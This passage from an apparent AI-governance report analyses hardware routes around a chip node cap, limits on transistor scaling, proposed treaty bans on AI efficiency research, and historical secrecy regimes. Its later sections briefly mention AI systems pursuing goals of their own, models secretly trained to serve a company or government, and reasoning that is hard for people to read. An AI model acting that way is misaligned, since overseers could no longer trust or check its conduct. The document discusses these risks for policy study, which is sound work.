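In 2025 the US company Lightmatter demonstrated a photonic processor that ran standard AI models at nearly the accuracy of ordinary chips. It performed about 65 trillion 16-bit operations per second on 78 watts, or about 0.8 trillion per watt, compared with 1.4 trillion for an H100 at peak. Photonic computing therefore does not yet threaten a node cap, though it has more room to improve than conventional electronics.

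Photonic chips would also be hard to cap by restricting lithography. Their light-carrying channels are hundreds of nanometres wide, so fabs several generations old can print them. PauseAI's proposal to restrict photonic chips separately would address this, but inspectors would have to tell these chips apart from the optical parts that ordinary telecommunications need.

### Computing inside memory

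Moving data often takes far more energy than calculating with it. In Dally's figures, reading a 32-bit number from DRAM takes 640 picojoules, about 170 times as much as multiplying it. Several companies therefore put memory and arithmetic circuits on the same chip.

The most mature designs are digital and use SRAM, a fast memory that fabs build from the same transistors as the processor. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* (Shafiq and Biewer, 2026) gives a bandwidth of 150 TB/s for a Groq chip, compared with 8 TB/s for Nvidia's B200. Nvidia paid $20 billion to license Groq's technology.

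Older fabs can make such chips. IBM built its NorthPole chip on a 12 nm process, and in 2023 reported that the chip recognised about 25 times as many images per joule as a GPU from a similar process. But SRAM takes up a lot of space. Groq's first chip, made at 14 nm, holds only 230 MB, so a model with 70 GB of weights would need more than 300 of them, and the gain in speed would require much more silicon.

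Analog designs could save more energy. They store each weight as the conductance of a tiny component in a grid, meaning how easily current flows through it. When the chip applies a voltage to each row, the current leaving a column is

current = sum of (voltage × conductance)

This is exactly the multiply-and-add that AI models need, and the whole grid does it at once.

The drawback is noise, since conductances vary from one component to the next and drift over time. Averaging repeated readings reduces random noise only with the square root of their number, so each extra bit of precision takes four times as many readings, and going from 4 to 8 bits would take 256 times as many. Converting between analog and digital signals also uses up some of the saving. Analog chips may suit small models that tolerate errors, but nobody has used them to train a frontier model.

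Chips that compute inside memory also avoid some existing limits. The US rule of January 2026 measures DRAM bandwidth, and a chip that uses only SRAM has none. Regulators could count SRAM bandwidth too, but ordinary processors contain small amounts of equally fast memory, so a workable rule would have to be based on the memory's capacity as well as its speed.

### Chips built for one kind of model

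A chip can give up flexibility for speed. Google's TPUs specialise in the calculations common to most AI models, and some start-ups go further. Taalas etches one model's weights into the chip's wiring, so the chip never has to fetch them. The company's first chip runs a model with 8 billion parameters at about 17,000 tokens per second for one user, roughly 100 times the speed of an H100.

Such a chip cannot train a new model, and it becomes obsolete when developers replace the model it contains. It is also of little use for reinforcement learning, which changes the weights during training. It could still make a dangerous model very cheap to run, or produce large amounts of synthetic data for training other models. A node cap would not prevent this, and a limit based on FLOP would be hard to apply to a chip that runs no ordinary program.

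The ideas behind new architectures and number formats spread as algorithms do, because companies publish them. The industry has also adopted some short formats as open standards. AI is also making chips quicker to design. Shafiq and Biewer report Dally as saying that adapting Nvidia's library of basic circuits to a new process once took eight people about ten months, and that an AI tool now does it overnight on one GPU. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, expects the full design cycle to fall from about 18 months to weeks.

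Unlike an algorithm, a new chip design is useless until a fab makes the chip. The fab needs a set of masks for each design, so inspectors could require approval before production starts. They would have to judge whether a design is an improvement. That takes more expertise than checking a lithography machine, but it would still be easier than finding every researcher with a new idea.

### Larger clusters

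The simplest way to make up for weaker chips is to use more of them. According to Epoch AI, the computing performance of the leading AI supercomputers has grown 2.5x a year since 2019, much faster than that of individual chips.

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which it introduced in 2025, shows what this costs on an older process. The system links 384 of its Ascend 910C chips, made on a 7 nm-class process, through thousands of optical modules. The table compares it with Nvidia's rack of the same period, using estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis and reported prices:

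| | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | Nvidia GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 |
| Peak 16-bit FLOP per second | 3.0 × 10^17 | 1.8 × 10^17 |
| HBM capacity | 49 TB | 14 TB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,229 TB/s | 576 TB/s |
| Power | 559 kW | 145 kW |
| Price | about $8 million | about $3 million |

Huawei's CloudMatrix system is faster overall than Nvidia's rack, but for the same amount of computing it uses about 2.3 times as much energy and costs about 1.6 times as much. If both reached 40% of their peak speed, 100 CloudMatrix systems could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in a little over three months. They would cost about $800 million and draw 56 megawatts. Matching that would take about 167 Nvidia racks, which would cost $500 million and draw 24 megawatts. A government could easily pay the extra $300 million and supply the extra 32 megawatts.

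The comparison overstates China's manufacturing ability, because early 910C chips contained dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Huawei also makes relatively few chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite an estimate that its production capacity was 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025 and would fall to 2.2% by 2027.

Huawei nevertheless plans much larger systems. In September 2025 it announced the Atlas 950, due in late 2026, which would link 8,192 chips and perform 8 × 10^18 operations per second at 8-bit precision. Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack, planned for the second half of 2026, would perform 1.2 × 10^18 with 72 chip packages. The Atlas 950 would therefore be nearly seven times as fast as one Nvidia rack but use more than 100 times as many chips.

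A node cap leaves a large gap because developers could still gain computing power by linking many permitted chips into clusters. But large clusters are hard to hide because they need many chips and a lot of power, so limits on chip numbers and inspections of data centres would catch them more reliably than any rule about transistors.

### How much each route could add

The estimates below are rough, and they overlap because faster arithmetic helps little if memory cannot keep up. If better designs, shorter number formats and faster memory together quadrupled computing per dollar, that would equal about three and a half years of progress at the recent rate of 49% a year. Capping packaging and HBM along with the node would remove part of this gain but leave most improvements in chip design.

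| Route | Plausible further gain at a fixed node | Readiness in 2026 | Ease of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | About 2x from 8 to 4 bits, and at most 4x beyond that | 4-bit chips on sale; shorter formats mostly research | Hard to stop the ideas; possible to refuse new chips at the fab |
| General chip design | About 1.1x a year, or perhaps a one-off 2x from specialisation | In use | Hard, for the same reason |
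| Advanced packaging | 5x as much silicon per package, but much less per dollar | Mass production | Fairly easy now, harder as suppliers multiply |
| High-bandwidth memory | Up to 5x the bandwidth per package | Mass production | Fairly easy, if China takes part |
| Optical links | 1.1x to 1.4x in training, and larger clusters | Entering mass production | Moderate, because telecommunications use similar parts |
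| Photonic computing | Unproven | Prototypes | Hard, because older fabs can make the chips |
| Digital computing in memory | Large for running models, at the cost of more silicon | On sale | Hard, because older fabs can make the chips |
| Analog computing in memory | Large energy savings at low precision; unproven for large models | Mostly research | Hard, because older fabs can make the chips |
| Chips built for one model | Up to about 100x in speed for one user; none for training other models | First products | Moderate, because each design needs its own masks |
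| Larger clusters | Limited mainly by money, power and chip supply | In use | Easy to detect, but a node cap does not cover them |

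## Whether transistor scaling will stop by itself

Governments would have little reason to freeze chip progress if it were about to stop by itself. Most estimates leave room for chips to keep improving well into the 2030s, although Stratechery's *China Chips and Moore's Law* notes that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has repeatedly said that Moore's law is dead. Transistors are shrinking more slowly and at greater expense, which makes a deliberate freeze easier in some ways and less useful in others.

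### Moore's law and Dennard scaling

Moore's law began as an observation about cost. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components per chip that gave the lowest cost per component was doubling every year. In 1975 he revised the pace to a doubling every two years. Stratechery puts the pace over the past decade at a doubling about every three years.

Dennard scaling is a separate rule, which Robert Dennard of IBM published in 1974. It explains why smaller transistors once made chips faster without making them hotter. The power that a transistor uses is proportional to

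capacitance × voltage² × switches per second

Capacitance is the amount of charge needed to switch the transistor at a given voltage. Suppose engineers reduce every dimension and the voltage to 0.7 times their old values. Capacitance falls to 0.7 times its old value and the square of the voltage to about half, while the transistor can switch 1.4 times as often. Its power use therefore halves, as does its area. Each square millimetre holds twice as many transistors, and they run 40% faster, but it gives off no more heat.

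Lowering the voltage with each shrink stopped working around 2005, because transistors leak too much current and become unreliable when the voltage gets too low. In January 2017 An Steegen of the Belgian chip research centre imec said that "happy scaling" had ended 10 to 12 years earlier. Chips still run at roughly 0.7 volts. At a fixed voltage, a shrink that fits twice as many transistors into the same area cuts the energy of each switch by only 30%, so heat per square millimetre rises by 40% even if the chip runs no faster. Designers responded by adding more processor cores instead of raising the speed of each one.

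Transistors are still getting denser, and each new generation uses less energy per switch because capacitance keeps falling (*Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems*, 2026).

### How much efficiency physics leaves

The most basic limit on a computer's energy use comes from thermodynamics. In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least this much heat:

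*k* × *T* × ln 2

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin) and *T* is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature, about 300 K, the Landauer limit is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. An H100 uses about 7 × 10^-13 joules for each 16-bit operation, roughly 250 million times as much. But one operation erases many bits, and a transistor that stored a bit with energy near the Landauer limit would make constant errors, so the practical limit is much closer to what the H100 already uses.

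Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated the practical limit for CMOS, the standard technology of today's chips. They added the energy of switching transistors to the energy of charging the wires between them:

energy per operation = *Q* × *N* + *c* × *L* × *N* × *V*²

| Quantity | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| *Q*, energy per switch | 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules | The Landauer limit plus a margin for reliability |
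| *N*, switches (and wires charged) per 4-bit operation | 30 to 3,000 | A minimal multiplier circuit, up to one with heavy control circuitry |
| *c*, wire capacitance per metre | 2 × 10^-11 to 2 × 10^-10 farads | A tenfold improvement, up to today's value |
| *L*, average wire length | 12.5 to 190 nm | Five times the distance between transistor gates |
| *V*, voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts | Low-voltage experiments, up to the industry's forecast |

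Drawing random values from these ranges gave a central estimate of 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule. A 16-bit operation takes about 16 times as much energy, so the 16-bit equivalent is 2.9 × 10^14 operations per joule, or 207 times the efficiency of the H100. The range within one standard deviation is about 40 to 1,000 times the H100's efficiency.

Voltage has a large effect on the limit because the formula squares it. If voltage never fell below 0.6 volts and every other quantity stayed in the middle of its range, the limit would be about 3.6 times lower. Voltage has fallen little since 2005, so the remaining gain could well be closer to 60-fold than 200-fold.

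The estimate covers only digital chips that store information as electric charge, keep memory apart from logic and lose the energy of each switch as heat. Reversible computing, which would recover most of that energy, could exceed the limit, as could analog chips, computing inside memory and new nanomaterials. However, the estimate leaves out most of the energy needed to fetch data from external memory, about 5 × 10^-12 joules per bit today, so complete systems may improve less than estimated.

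More recent work disagrees on how much room is left. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the floor for conventional chips at about 10^-13 joules per operation, only seven times better than the H100. Ho and colleagues, whom it cites, have a central estimate of the limit for 16-bit operations that is about 30 times lower. Current systems may already have reached the supposed floor. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) estimates that Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin systems perform 10^12 to 10^13 operations per joule when running AI models, and the top of that range equals 10^-13 joules per operation. Much of the disagreement probably comes from comparing operations on numbers of different lengths, since a 4-bit operation needs far less energy than a 16-bit one.

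### Turning the headroom into years

The energy efficiency of leading AI chips has risen about 40% a year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). If that continued from the H100's launch in 2022, chips would reach the various limits at these dates:

| Estimate of the limit | Gain over the H100 | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor of 10^-13 joules per operation | 7x | 6 | 2028 |
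| Ho and colleagues, one standard deviation low | 41x | 11 | 2033 |
| Ho and colleagues, central | 207x | 16 | 2038 |
| Ho and colleagues, one standard deviation high | 1,040x | 21 | 2043 |

Progress would probably slow before reaching any of these limits, so it would reach them later. At the slower pace that Ho and colleagues cite for graphics chips, a doubling every 2.7 years, progress would reach the central estimate of the limit in about 2043.

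A limit on energy efficiency would eventually limit performance per dollar too. Ho and colleagues calculate that running an H100 at full power for five years costs about $3,000 in electricity, compared with $30,000 for the chip. If chips became free but no more efficient, computing would get only 11 times cheaper. At the recent 49% yearly rise in performance per dollar, that would take about six years. If chips also became 207 times more efficient, computing would get about 2,300 times cheaper, which would take 19 years at the same rate.

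These ceilings depend heavily on the price of electricity and the number of bits used to represent each number. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, starts from the same efficiency limit but assumes 4-bit numbers and electricity at about one cent per kilowatt-hour, a tenth of the price Ho and colleagues assume. *GATE* allows computing to become 100,000 times cheaper than today, but warns that other bottlenecks may take effect first.

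### Fabs, firms and researchers

Rising costs could stop transistor scaling before physical limits do. Under Rock's law, the cost of chipmaking equipment doubles every four years. Fab costs have risen more slowly than that. *Slowing Moore's Law* quotes a 2003 rebuttal that put the cost of a fab at about $2 billion that year, when the rule implied $10 billion. TechSpot reports that the consultancy IBS has since estimated the cost of a 2 nm fab producing 50,000 wafers a month at about $28 billion, $8 billion more than a 3 nm fab. Fabs cost $1.5 billion in 1998, so this estimate implies a doubling about every six years.

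A fab that expensive can still pay for itself. Over five years it would make three million wafers, at a construction cost of about $9,300 each, and TSMC charges an estimated price of around $30,000 for a 2 nm wafer. But only a company with enough customers to fill such a fab can afford to build one, and few companies have that many. The consultancy Simon-Kucher counts a dozen leading-edge manufacturers in 2000, six in 2010 and three in 2026.

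Smaller transistors also no longer bring the large savings they once did. Stratechery divided TSMC's launch price for a wafer by the number of transistors that fit on it:

| Process | Year | Million transistors per mm² | Price per wafer | Price per billion transistors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 2004 | 3.4 | $1,650 | $6.87 |
| 28 nm | 2011 | 16.6 | $2,891 | $2.46 |
| 20 nm | 2014 | 20.9 | $3,677 | $2.49 |
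| 16 nm | 2015 | 28.9 | $3,984 | $1.95 |
| 7 nm | 2019 | 91.2 | $9,346 | $1.45 |
| 5 nm | 2020 | 138.2 | $16,988 | $1.74 |
| 3 nm (second version) | 2023 | 215.6 | $20,000 | $1.31 |

The price of a transistor fell about 14% a year from 2004 to 2011, but only about 5% a year over the next 12 years. It rose at 20 nm, when TSMC began to print layers in two passes, and again at 5 nm, the first process that needed EUV machines. Both times a later process brought it down.

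Others think the savings ended altogether. According to Zvi Or-Bach, Google's Milind Shah told a chip conference in 2023 that transistor costs had been flat since the 28 nm generation. Or-Bach predicted this in 2014, and he runs a company that promotes stacked chips as the alternative to shrinking transistors.

The price of 2 nm wafers will not soon show whether transistor scaling will stop by itself. Simon-Kucher calculates that they cost 50% more than 3 nm wafers, enough to make each transistor more expensive. PhoneArena cites a report that 3 nm wafers already cost $25,000 to $27,000. At those prices, 2 nm wafers cost only 10% to 20% more, but a billion 3 nm transistors now cost $1.64 to $1.77, more than the same number of 7 nm transistors cost at launch.

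Each advance also takes more research than it used to. Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Their measure of research productivity fell by about 7% a year, which halves it every decade. The industry kept up Moore's law only because it kept hiring more researchers. Governments could therefore slow progress by freezing research budgets, without banning research.

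### What the industry plans to build

The industry has predicted the end of shrinking before. Its 2015 roadmap suggested that shrinking transistors would stop being worthwhile by 2021, according to *Transistors may stop shrinking in five years* (Physics Today, 2016). *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024* (Merritt, 2017) reported that engineers working on the next roadmap had moved the end of traditional scaling to about 2024. Chipmakers are still shrinking transistors in 2026, but both forecasts were right that they would rely more on stacking.

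Imec's latest roadmap shows how that would happen. The figures below come from Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*. Gate pitch is the distance between neighbouring transistor gates, and cell height is one side of the standard blocks that designers build circuits from. Their product is a rough measure of the area logic takes up.

| Node | Expected year | Gate pitch | Cell height | Density compared with 2 nm |
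|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 ("2 nm") | Now | 48 nm | 132 nm | 1.0x |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 nm | 115 nm | 1.2x |
| A10 | 2030–2031 | 42 nm | 98 nm | 1.5x |
| A7 | 2033 | 42 nm | 80 nm | 1.9x |
| A5 | 2035–2036 | 42 nm | 64 nm | 2.4x |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 nm | 50 nm | 3.2x |

Gate pitch stops shrinking around 2030. From about 2033, imec expects chipmakers to save space by placing one transistor on top of another. Transistor density would rise 3.2-fold in 12 years, or double about every seven years. If it doubled every two years, the pace Moore set in 1975, it would rise 64-fold.

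The later steps are uncertain. The last one may need a new generation of EUV machines, which Simon-Kucher thinks could cost more than $700 million each. *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026) gives a version of the roadmap that runs to 2041, when materials only a few atoms thick might replace silicon. *Post-silicon era gets closer as industry giants crack the 2D transistor scaling* (James, 2026) reports that imec, ASML and TSMC have already made transistors from such materials with standard production tools, and that 94% of them worked. These materials fall outside the assumptions of Ho and colleagues, so they might also raise the efficiency limit.

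TSMC's plans for the next few years match imec's. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026) reports that TSMC's A14 process, due in 2028, will fit 1.23 times as much logic into the same area as N2. It will run 10% to 15% faster at the same power, or use 25% to 30% less power at the same speed. A13 will follow in 2029 and save another 6% of area. *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design* (Shilov, 2026) reports that in November 2026 TSMC released the tools that let customers design chips for A14.

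TSMC, the leading chipmaker, doesn't need high-NA EUV machines for any of its processes through 2029, and one of its executives called them "very, very expensive". A ban on those machines would therefore not affect TSMC's published plans for at least three years. It would affect Intel sooner, because Intel intends to use them from 2027 or 2028.

### Whether the slowdown makes a freeze easier

Governments could negotiate a halt with almost all the important companies together, because only three manufacturers are at the leading edge and only one company supplies EUV machines. Those companies and their customers would also give up less than they would have in the 1990s, when each new process made chips much faster and much cheaper.

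But giving up a small gain also delays progress only slightly. Cutting power use by 25% to 30% every three years raises efficiency by 10% to 13% a year, whereas the efficiency of leading AI chips has risen by 40% a year. Better packaging and chip design account for much of the difference. If smaller transistors were the only source of progress, the remaining 207-fold gain would take 45 to 56 years.

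Chipmakers also act as if the remaining gains matter. Kwon (2026) reports in *대만 TSMC, 내년 4월 '1.4나노 반도체' 시험생산...6개월 단축* that TSMC's factory for A14 is about six months ahead of schedule, with trial production due to start after its first building is finished in April 2027. Samsung aims to mass-produce its own 1.4 nm chips in 2029. Companies spending tens of billions of dollars on these processes would resist a freeze, even if each step now brings smaller gains than it used to.

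A plateau, like a freeze, would also help countries that are behind. If density doubles every two years, the leading chipmaker fits 5.7 times as many transistors into the same area as one that is five years behind. If density doubles every seven years, as in imec's roadmap, the leader fits only 1.6 times as many. Stratechery argued in 2023 that US export controls make sense only if Moore's law continues, because the gap between American and Chinese chips then keeps growing.

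New companies can also catch up. Japan's Rapidus plans to start making 2 nm chips in 2027 at about $20,000 a wafer, according to Shilov (2026), in *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus to offer lower wafer pricing than TSMC*. If it succeeds, the number of leading-edge manufacturers will rise for the first time in decades.

China would have less reason to reject an international freeze if its chips were nearly as good as Taiwan's. But enforcement would be harder, because more countries could make advanced chips without help. Governments that want to use the industry's concentration would therefore have to act before the plateau, while the leading companies still have more to lose.

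Waiting for transistor scaling to stop by itself would also do nothing to slow gains in algorithmic efficiency. Chips would reach the limit around 2038, by the central estimate of Ho and colleagues. If algorithms kept improving 3x a year until then, the computing needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of about 500,000 from its 2026 level. Algorithms may reach limits of their own long before that.

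## Restricting research that makes AI more efficient

Algorithms could keep improving long after transistors stopped shrinking, so governments that wanted to keep compute scarce for decades would have to slow research as well. Barnett thinks they would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. Governments could ban the research, or allow it and keep the results secret.

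### The rules in Article VIII

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has proposed two versions of its rules. Article VIII of a draft treaty on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would restrict five kinds of research. The agreement by Scher and colleagues has a narrower list of four.

| Subject | Broader draft | Narrower draft |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Better ways to create frontier models that raise capability, or make AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use | Only methods that would significantly raise general capability towards superintelligence, or dramatically cut the computing it needs |
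| Training outside large data centres | Distributed training, and training designed for consumer hardware | Only methods that would allow superintelligence outside monitored facilities, or that aim to evade the compute thresholds |
| Other kinds of AI | All research into approaches beyond machine learning | No separate category, but restricted if it would materially advance superintelligence |
| Chip manufacturing | Advances in making AI chips or their parts | The same |
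| Chip design | Faster or more efficient AI chips | The same |

The narrower draft also explicitly permits research on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling.

Restricting some of these categories of research protects the inspections that the rest of the agreement depends on. Distributed training would let people combine many clusters that are each too small to attract attention. More efficient chips need less electricity, which makes a data centre easier to hide.

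The restrictions on training methods are meant to stop sudden jumps as well as steady progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress. If another such jump came during a halt, governments might have little time to lower their thresholds.

An international body's Research Controls division would sort restricted research into two classes, controlled and banned. Scientists could continue controlled research if their government monitored it and let the division review it. Banned research would be illegal everywhere, and governments could not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish it, or supply chips for it. The list covers many kinds of support so that if a company in one country hired a researcher in a second to operate chips in a third, each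 of the three governments would have something to prohibit.

Each country would set up an agency to explain the rules to researchers, punish violations and receive reports from people who accidentally made a forbidden discovery. Inspectors would check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods. This would stop anyone from testing a secret discovery on the large, monitored clusters where it would be most useful.

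In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) guesses that making frontier research a crime would reduce effort on it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If a tenth of the effort remained and progress slowed in proportion, methods that now improve 3x a year would improve by about 12% a year, and those that now improve 6x a year would improve by about 20%. Even if chips kept getting cheaper at the recent rate, the cost of a capability would take 16 to 18 years to fall 10,000-fold, compared with four to six years without any freeze. The real slowdown could well be smaller, because those who continued the research could choose the most promising ideas.

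### Four test cases for the boundary

An optimiser is the procedure that adjusts a model's weights after each batch of training examples. The broader draft would restrict a new optimiser that reached the same result with half the FLOP. The narrower draft would restrict it only if officials decided that halving the computing was a "dramatic" reduction.

Officials might also have to decide before anyone knew how well the optimiser worked. In December 2024 the researcher Keller Jordan described an optimiser called Muon in a blog post, after using it to train small models quickly. Within three months the Chinese developer Moonshot reported that Muon needed about half as much computing as the usual optimiser to train language models. Nobody could have known this without larger experiments, the kind of research the treaty is meant to prevent.

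A routine that multiplies matrices (tables of numbers) 20% faster would make AI training almost 20% faster, because most of the arithmetic in AI is matrix multiplication. It would also speed up engineering simulations. The broader draft would probably restrict the routine, while the narrower draft would probably allow it because the gain is modest. But six such gains multiply to a factor of three, which equals a year of progress at the slower estimate. If regulators judged each improvement separately, they could approve all six.

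Neither version of the article mentions data, although better training data can make a model more capable without more computing. The rules could still cover a paper on how to select useful training text, because it describes a method. A collection of solved mathematics problems is harder to classify, because it may improve a model's reasoning in general. Scher accepts that data improvements are hard to define and suggests cruder limits, such as limits on the amount of AI-generated text in the training data or on the subjects the data covers.

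**Pure mathematics.** In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Programmers can apply his method repeatedly to the blocks of larger matrices and save more each time. Mathematicians have since found methods that need even fewer steps in theory, but they are only faster for matrices too large for any real computer. Such a proof doesn't improve any AI system, so neither draft seems to restrict it. Someone might still find a practical use for the idea years later, when the proof was already widely available.

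The broader draft's category for other kinds of AI would restrict more basic research. It could cover programs that reason by formal logic or evolve by trial and error, even those with no prospect of becoming dangerous. The narrower draft avoids this, but officials would have to predict which unproven approach might lead to superintelligence.

Both drafts leave hard cases to the Research Controls division, which could reinterpret the categories or change them. It needs this freedom because the field moves quickly, but scientists would have trouble knowing in advance what was illegal. Scher suggests having scientists register their plans before starting, which would prevent accidental violations and leave deliberate offenders with fewer excuses. He also warns that the later effects of research are inherently hard to predict.

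### Stopping research or stopping publication

A ban on research and a ban on publication can have opposite effects. Suppose a company finds a method that makes training three times cheaper. If it has to keep the method secret, its own AI improves, while everyone else pays the old price until they rediscover the method or someone leaks it. If it has to publish, costs fall for everyone at once, including the owners of hidden chips. The company then gains less from the discovery, so it has less reason to look for another. A ban on the research would prevent the discovery if people obeyed it.

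Leading AI companies already keep many of their methods secret for commercial reasons. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes how this affected METR, an organisation that assesses the dangers of AI models. METR had to show that any information about the companies that it wanted to publish was closely tied to the risk that AI systems might pursue goals of their own. It could not ask open questions such as how a company trains its models. Companies could redact parts of their answers, and for months only a small group inside METR could see and discuss all the material.

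This secrecy probably gains little time. Scher estimates that people relying on published work might be several months behind the leading companies. The secrecy also does nothing to slow the companies themselves.

### Plan A's case for publishing everything

Plan A would reverse current practice and make nearly all AI research public immediately. Under the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to the scenario, companies would develop new models in special data centres monitored by US and Chinese auditors. Anyone could request code and experimental results from these centres, or buy computing time there to run their own experiments.

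To keep model weights inside, the plan limits outgoing data to about one megabyte per second and records everything that leaves. The limit can protect weights but offers almost no protection for ideas. Sending a one-terabyte file of weights would take up the whole connection for nearly 12 days, whereas a description of a new algorithm could leave in seconds.

The supplement gives rough estimates of how much algorithmic progress would leak under three arrangements:

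| Arrangement | Share of progress that leaks | Hidden project's gain if companies improve 100-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly everything is public | 67% | 22x |
| Researchers come and go, but auditors filter reports | 47% | 9x |
| Researchers stay inside and cannot communicate | 14% | 2x |

The last column is correct only if the percentages refer to orders of magnitude, which the supplement does not specify. On these estimates, filtering reports would still let almost half of the progress leak, because researchers would remember what they had seen. Only confining the researchers would prevent most leaks, and outsiders would then have to trust the few auditors inside.

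Plan A accepts the leaks because it considers bad regulation a greater danger than secret projects. It argues that governments now depend for technical advice on AI companies' employees, who have a conflict of interest. If the evidence were public, academics and rival companies could check whether a new model was safe. Outsiders could also find out whether a company or government had trained a model to serve it secretly.

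Openness would also reduce the pressure on companies to race each other. Many researchers want AI systems to keep reasoning in readable text so that people can check it for signs of trouble. But each company has a reason to study less readable methods that might work better, since a rival could develop them first. If every company could see the others' research, none could gain a lasting advantage from such a method.

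Plan A would still restrict some research. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* explains that American and Chinese regulators would jointly ban the most dangerous lines of work, and that the public could see their evidence. The plan would also steer companies towards improvements that are hard to copy, such as huge collections of training tasks or software designed for particular hardware.

The supplement lists several drawbacks of openness. Companies might avoid safety tests whose results could embarrass them. The leading companies would lose their main advantage over competitors, and the United States would give up part of its lead over China, so both would probably object.

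### The case for punishing disclosure

When the AI Futures Project announced Plan A, one commenter argued that the plan regulates large data centres but lets researchers publish an algorithm that could make a small computer dangerous. The commenter wanted governments to restrict advanced AI knowledge to people with security clearances and make passing it on a serious crime. The commenter also wanted American and Chinese officials to be present in each other's laboratories.

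The commenter argued mainly that AI has advanced because researchers shared their discoveries. Google published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI and Anthropic later built their businesses on it. If each laboratory had to discover everything for itself, the whole field would slow down, which the commenter saw as most of the benefit.

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Plan A's writers, replied that such limits would make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks, on top of the usual harm from restricting speech. He was open to the limits if governments had the political will and found a way to reduce the damage.

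Another participant objected that if officials from both countries worked in the same laboratories, both governments would learn of any extremely efficient algorithm. Each could then run it in secret, and neither could be sure that the other had not. The participant conceded that this would still be very bad, but preferred it to giving the algorithm to everyone.

Supporters and opponents of secrecy worry about different people. Secrecy helps most if the main danger comes from small groups that could not discover the algorithm themselves. It helps much less if the danger comes from the leading companies or from governments, because they would already have the algorithm. Secrecy also has an advantage while people are unsure which policy is better, because a government can publish a secret method later but cannot make a published one secret again.

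### What earlier secrecy achieved

#### Fission research, 1939–40

Early in 1939, the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to stop publishing work on nuclear fission because he feared Nazi Germany would use it to build a bomb. This first attempt at secrecy failed when Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused and published that spring.

The second attempt worked better. In 1940 Szilard and others in the United States withheld several papers from publication, including one showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. According to a history quoted in *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Germany still had no working reactor when the war ended in 1945. Secrecy was only one of several reasons for this, and it worked partly because of the German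 scientists' error.

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on fission. He concluded from their absence that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

#### "Born secret" data and the hydrogen bomb

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen with no access to government files worked it out. Lawyers call such information "born secret". Mark and Scher point out that only governments are publicly known to have nuclear weapons. But nine countries have them, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949 with help from spies.

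Scarce materials also reinforced secrecy about nuclear weapons, because someone who learns how a bomb works still needs enriched uranium or plutonium. Running a better AI algorithm requires only chips, and fewer of them than before.

In March 1979 a US judge barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, which its author had pieced together from unclassified sources. In September a Wisconsin newspaper, the *Press Connection*, published a letter with similar information, and the government dropped the case. The order delayed publication by about six months, but it failed because other people could assemble the same facts from the same sources.

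#### Secret patents

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the US government issue secrecy orders that forbid inventors from disclosing the contents of their patent applications. A little over 6,000 orders were in force in 2022. Officials review them every year, and some have lasted for decades. Scher and colleagues note that hundreds of orders have concerned cryptography.

The system has lasted because inventors bring their ideas to one office before publishing them. AI researchers can post a paper without applying for a patent, and a company that wants to keep a method secret doesn't need one either.

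#### Cryptography papers, 1977–81

In 1977 an employee of the US National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes, warned an engineering society that papers at an upcoming conference might violate arms-export law. The researchers presented their work anyway. In 1978 the government imposed a secrecy order on a cipher device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, but withdrew it within months after protests.

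The agency wanted to review papers before publication. In 1981 a study group of academics and officials recommended that researchers submit them voluntarily. By then it was too late to protect the most important idea, public-key cryptography, which had been in print since 1976. It lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret key.

Controls on encryption products lasted much longer. Scher and colleagues report that US arms-export rules held back the private use of encryption until 1996. Officials could find these products because companies had to sell them openly, whereas researchers anywhere could read and build on a paper.

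#### Bird flu, 2011–12

In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets. That December, US government advisers asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details that would let others repeat the work.

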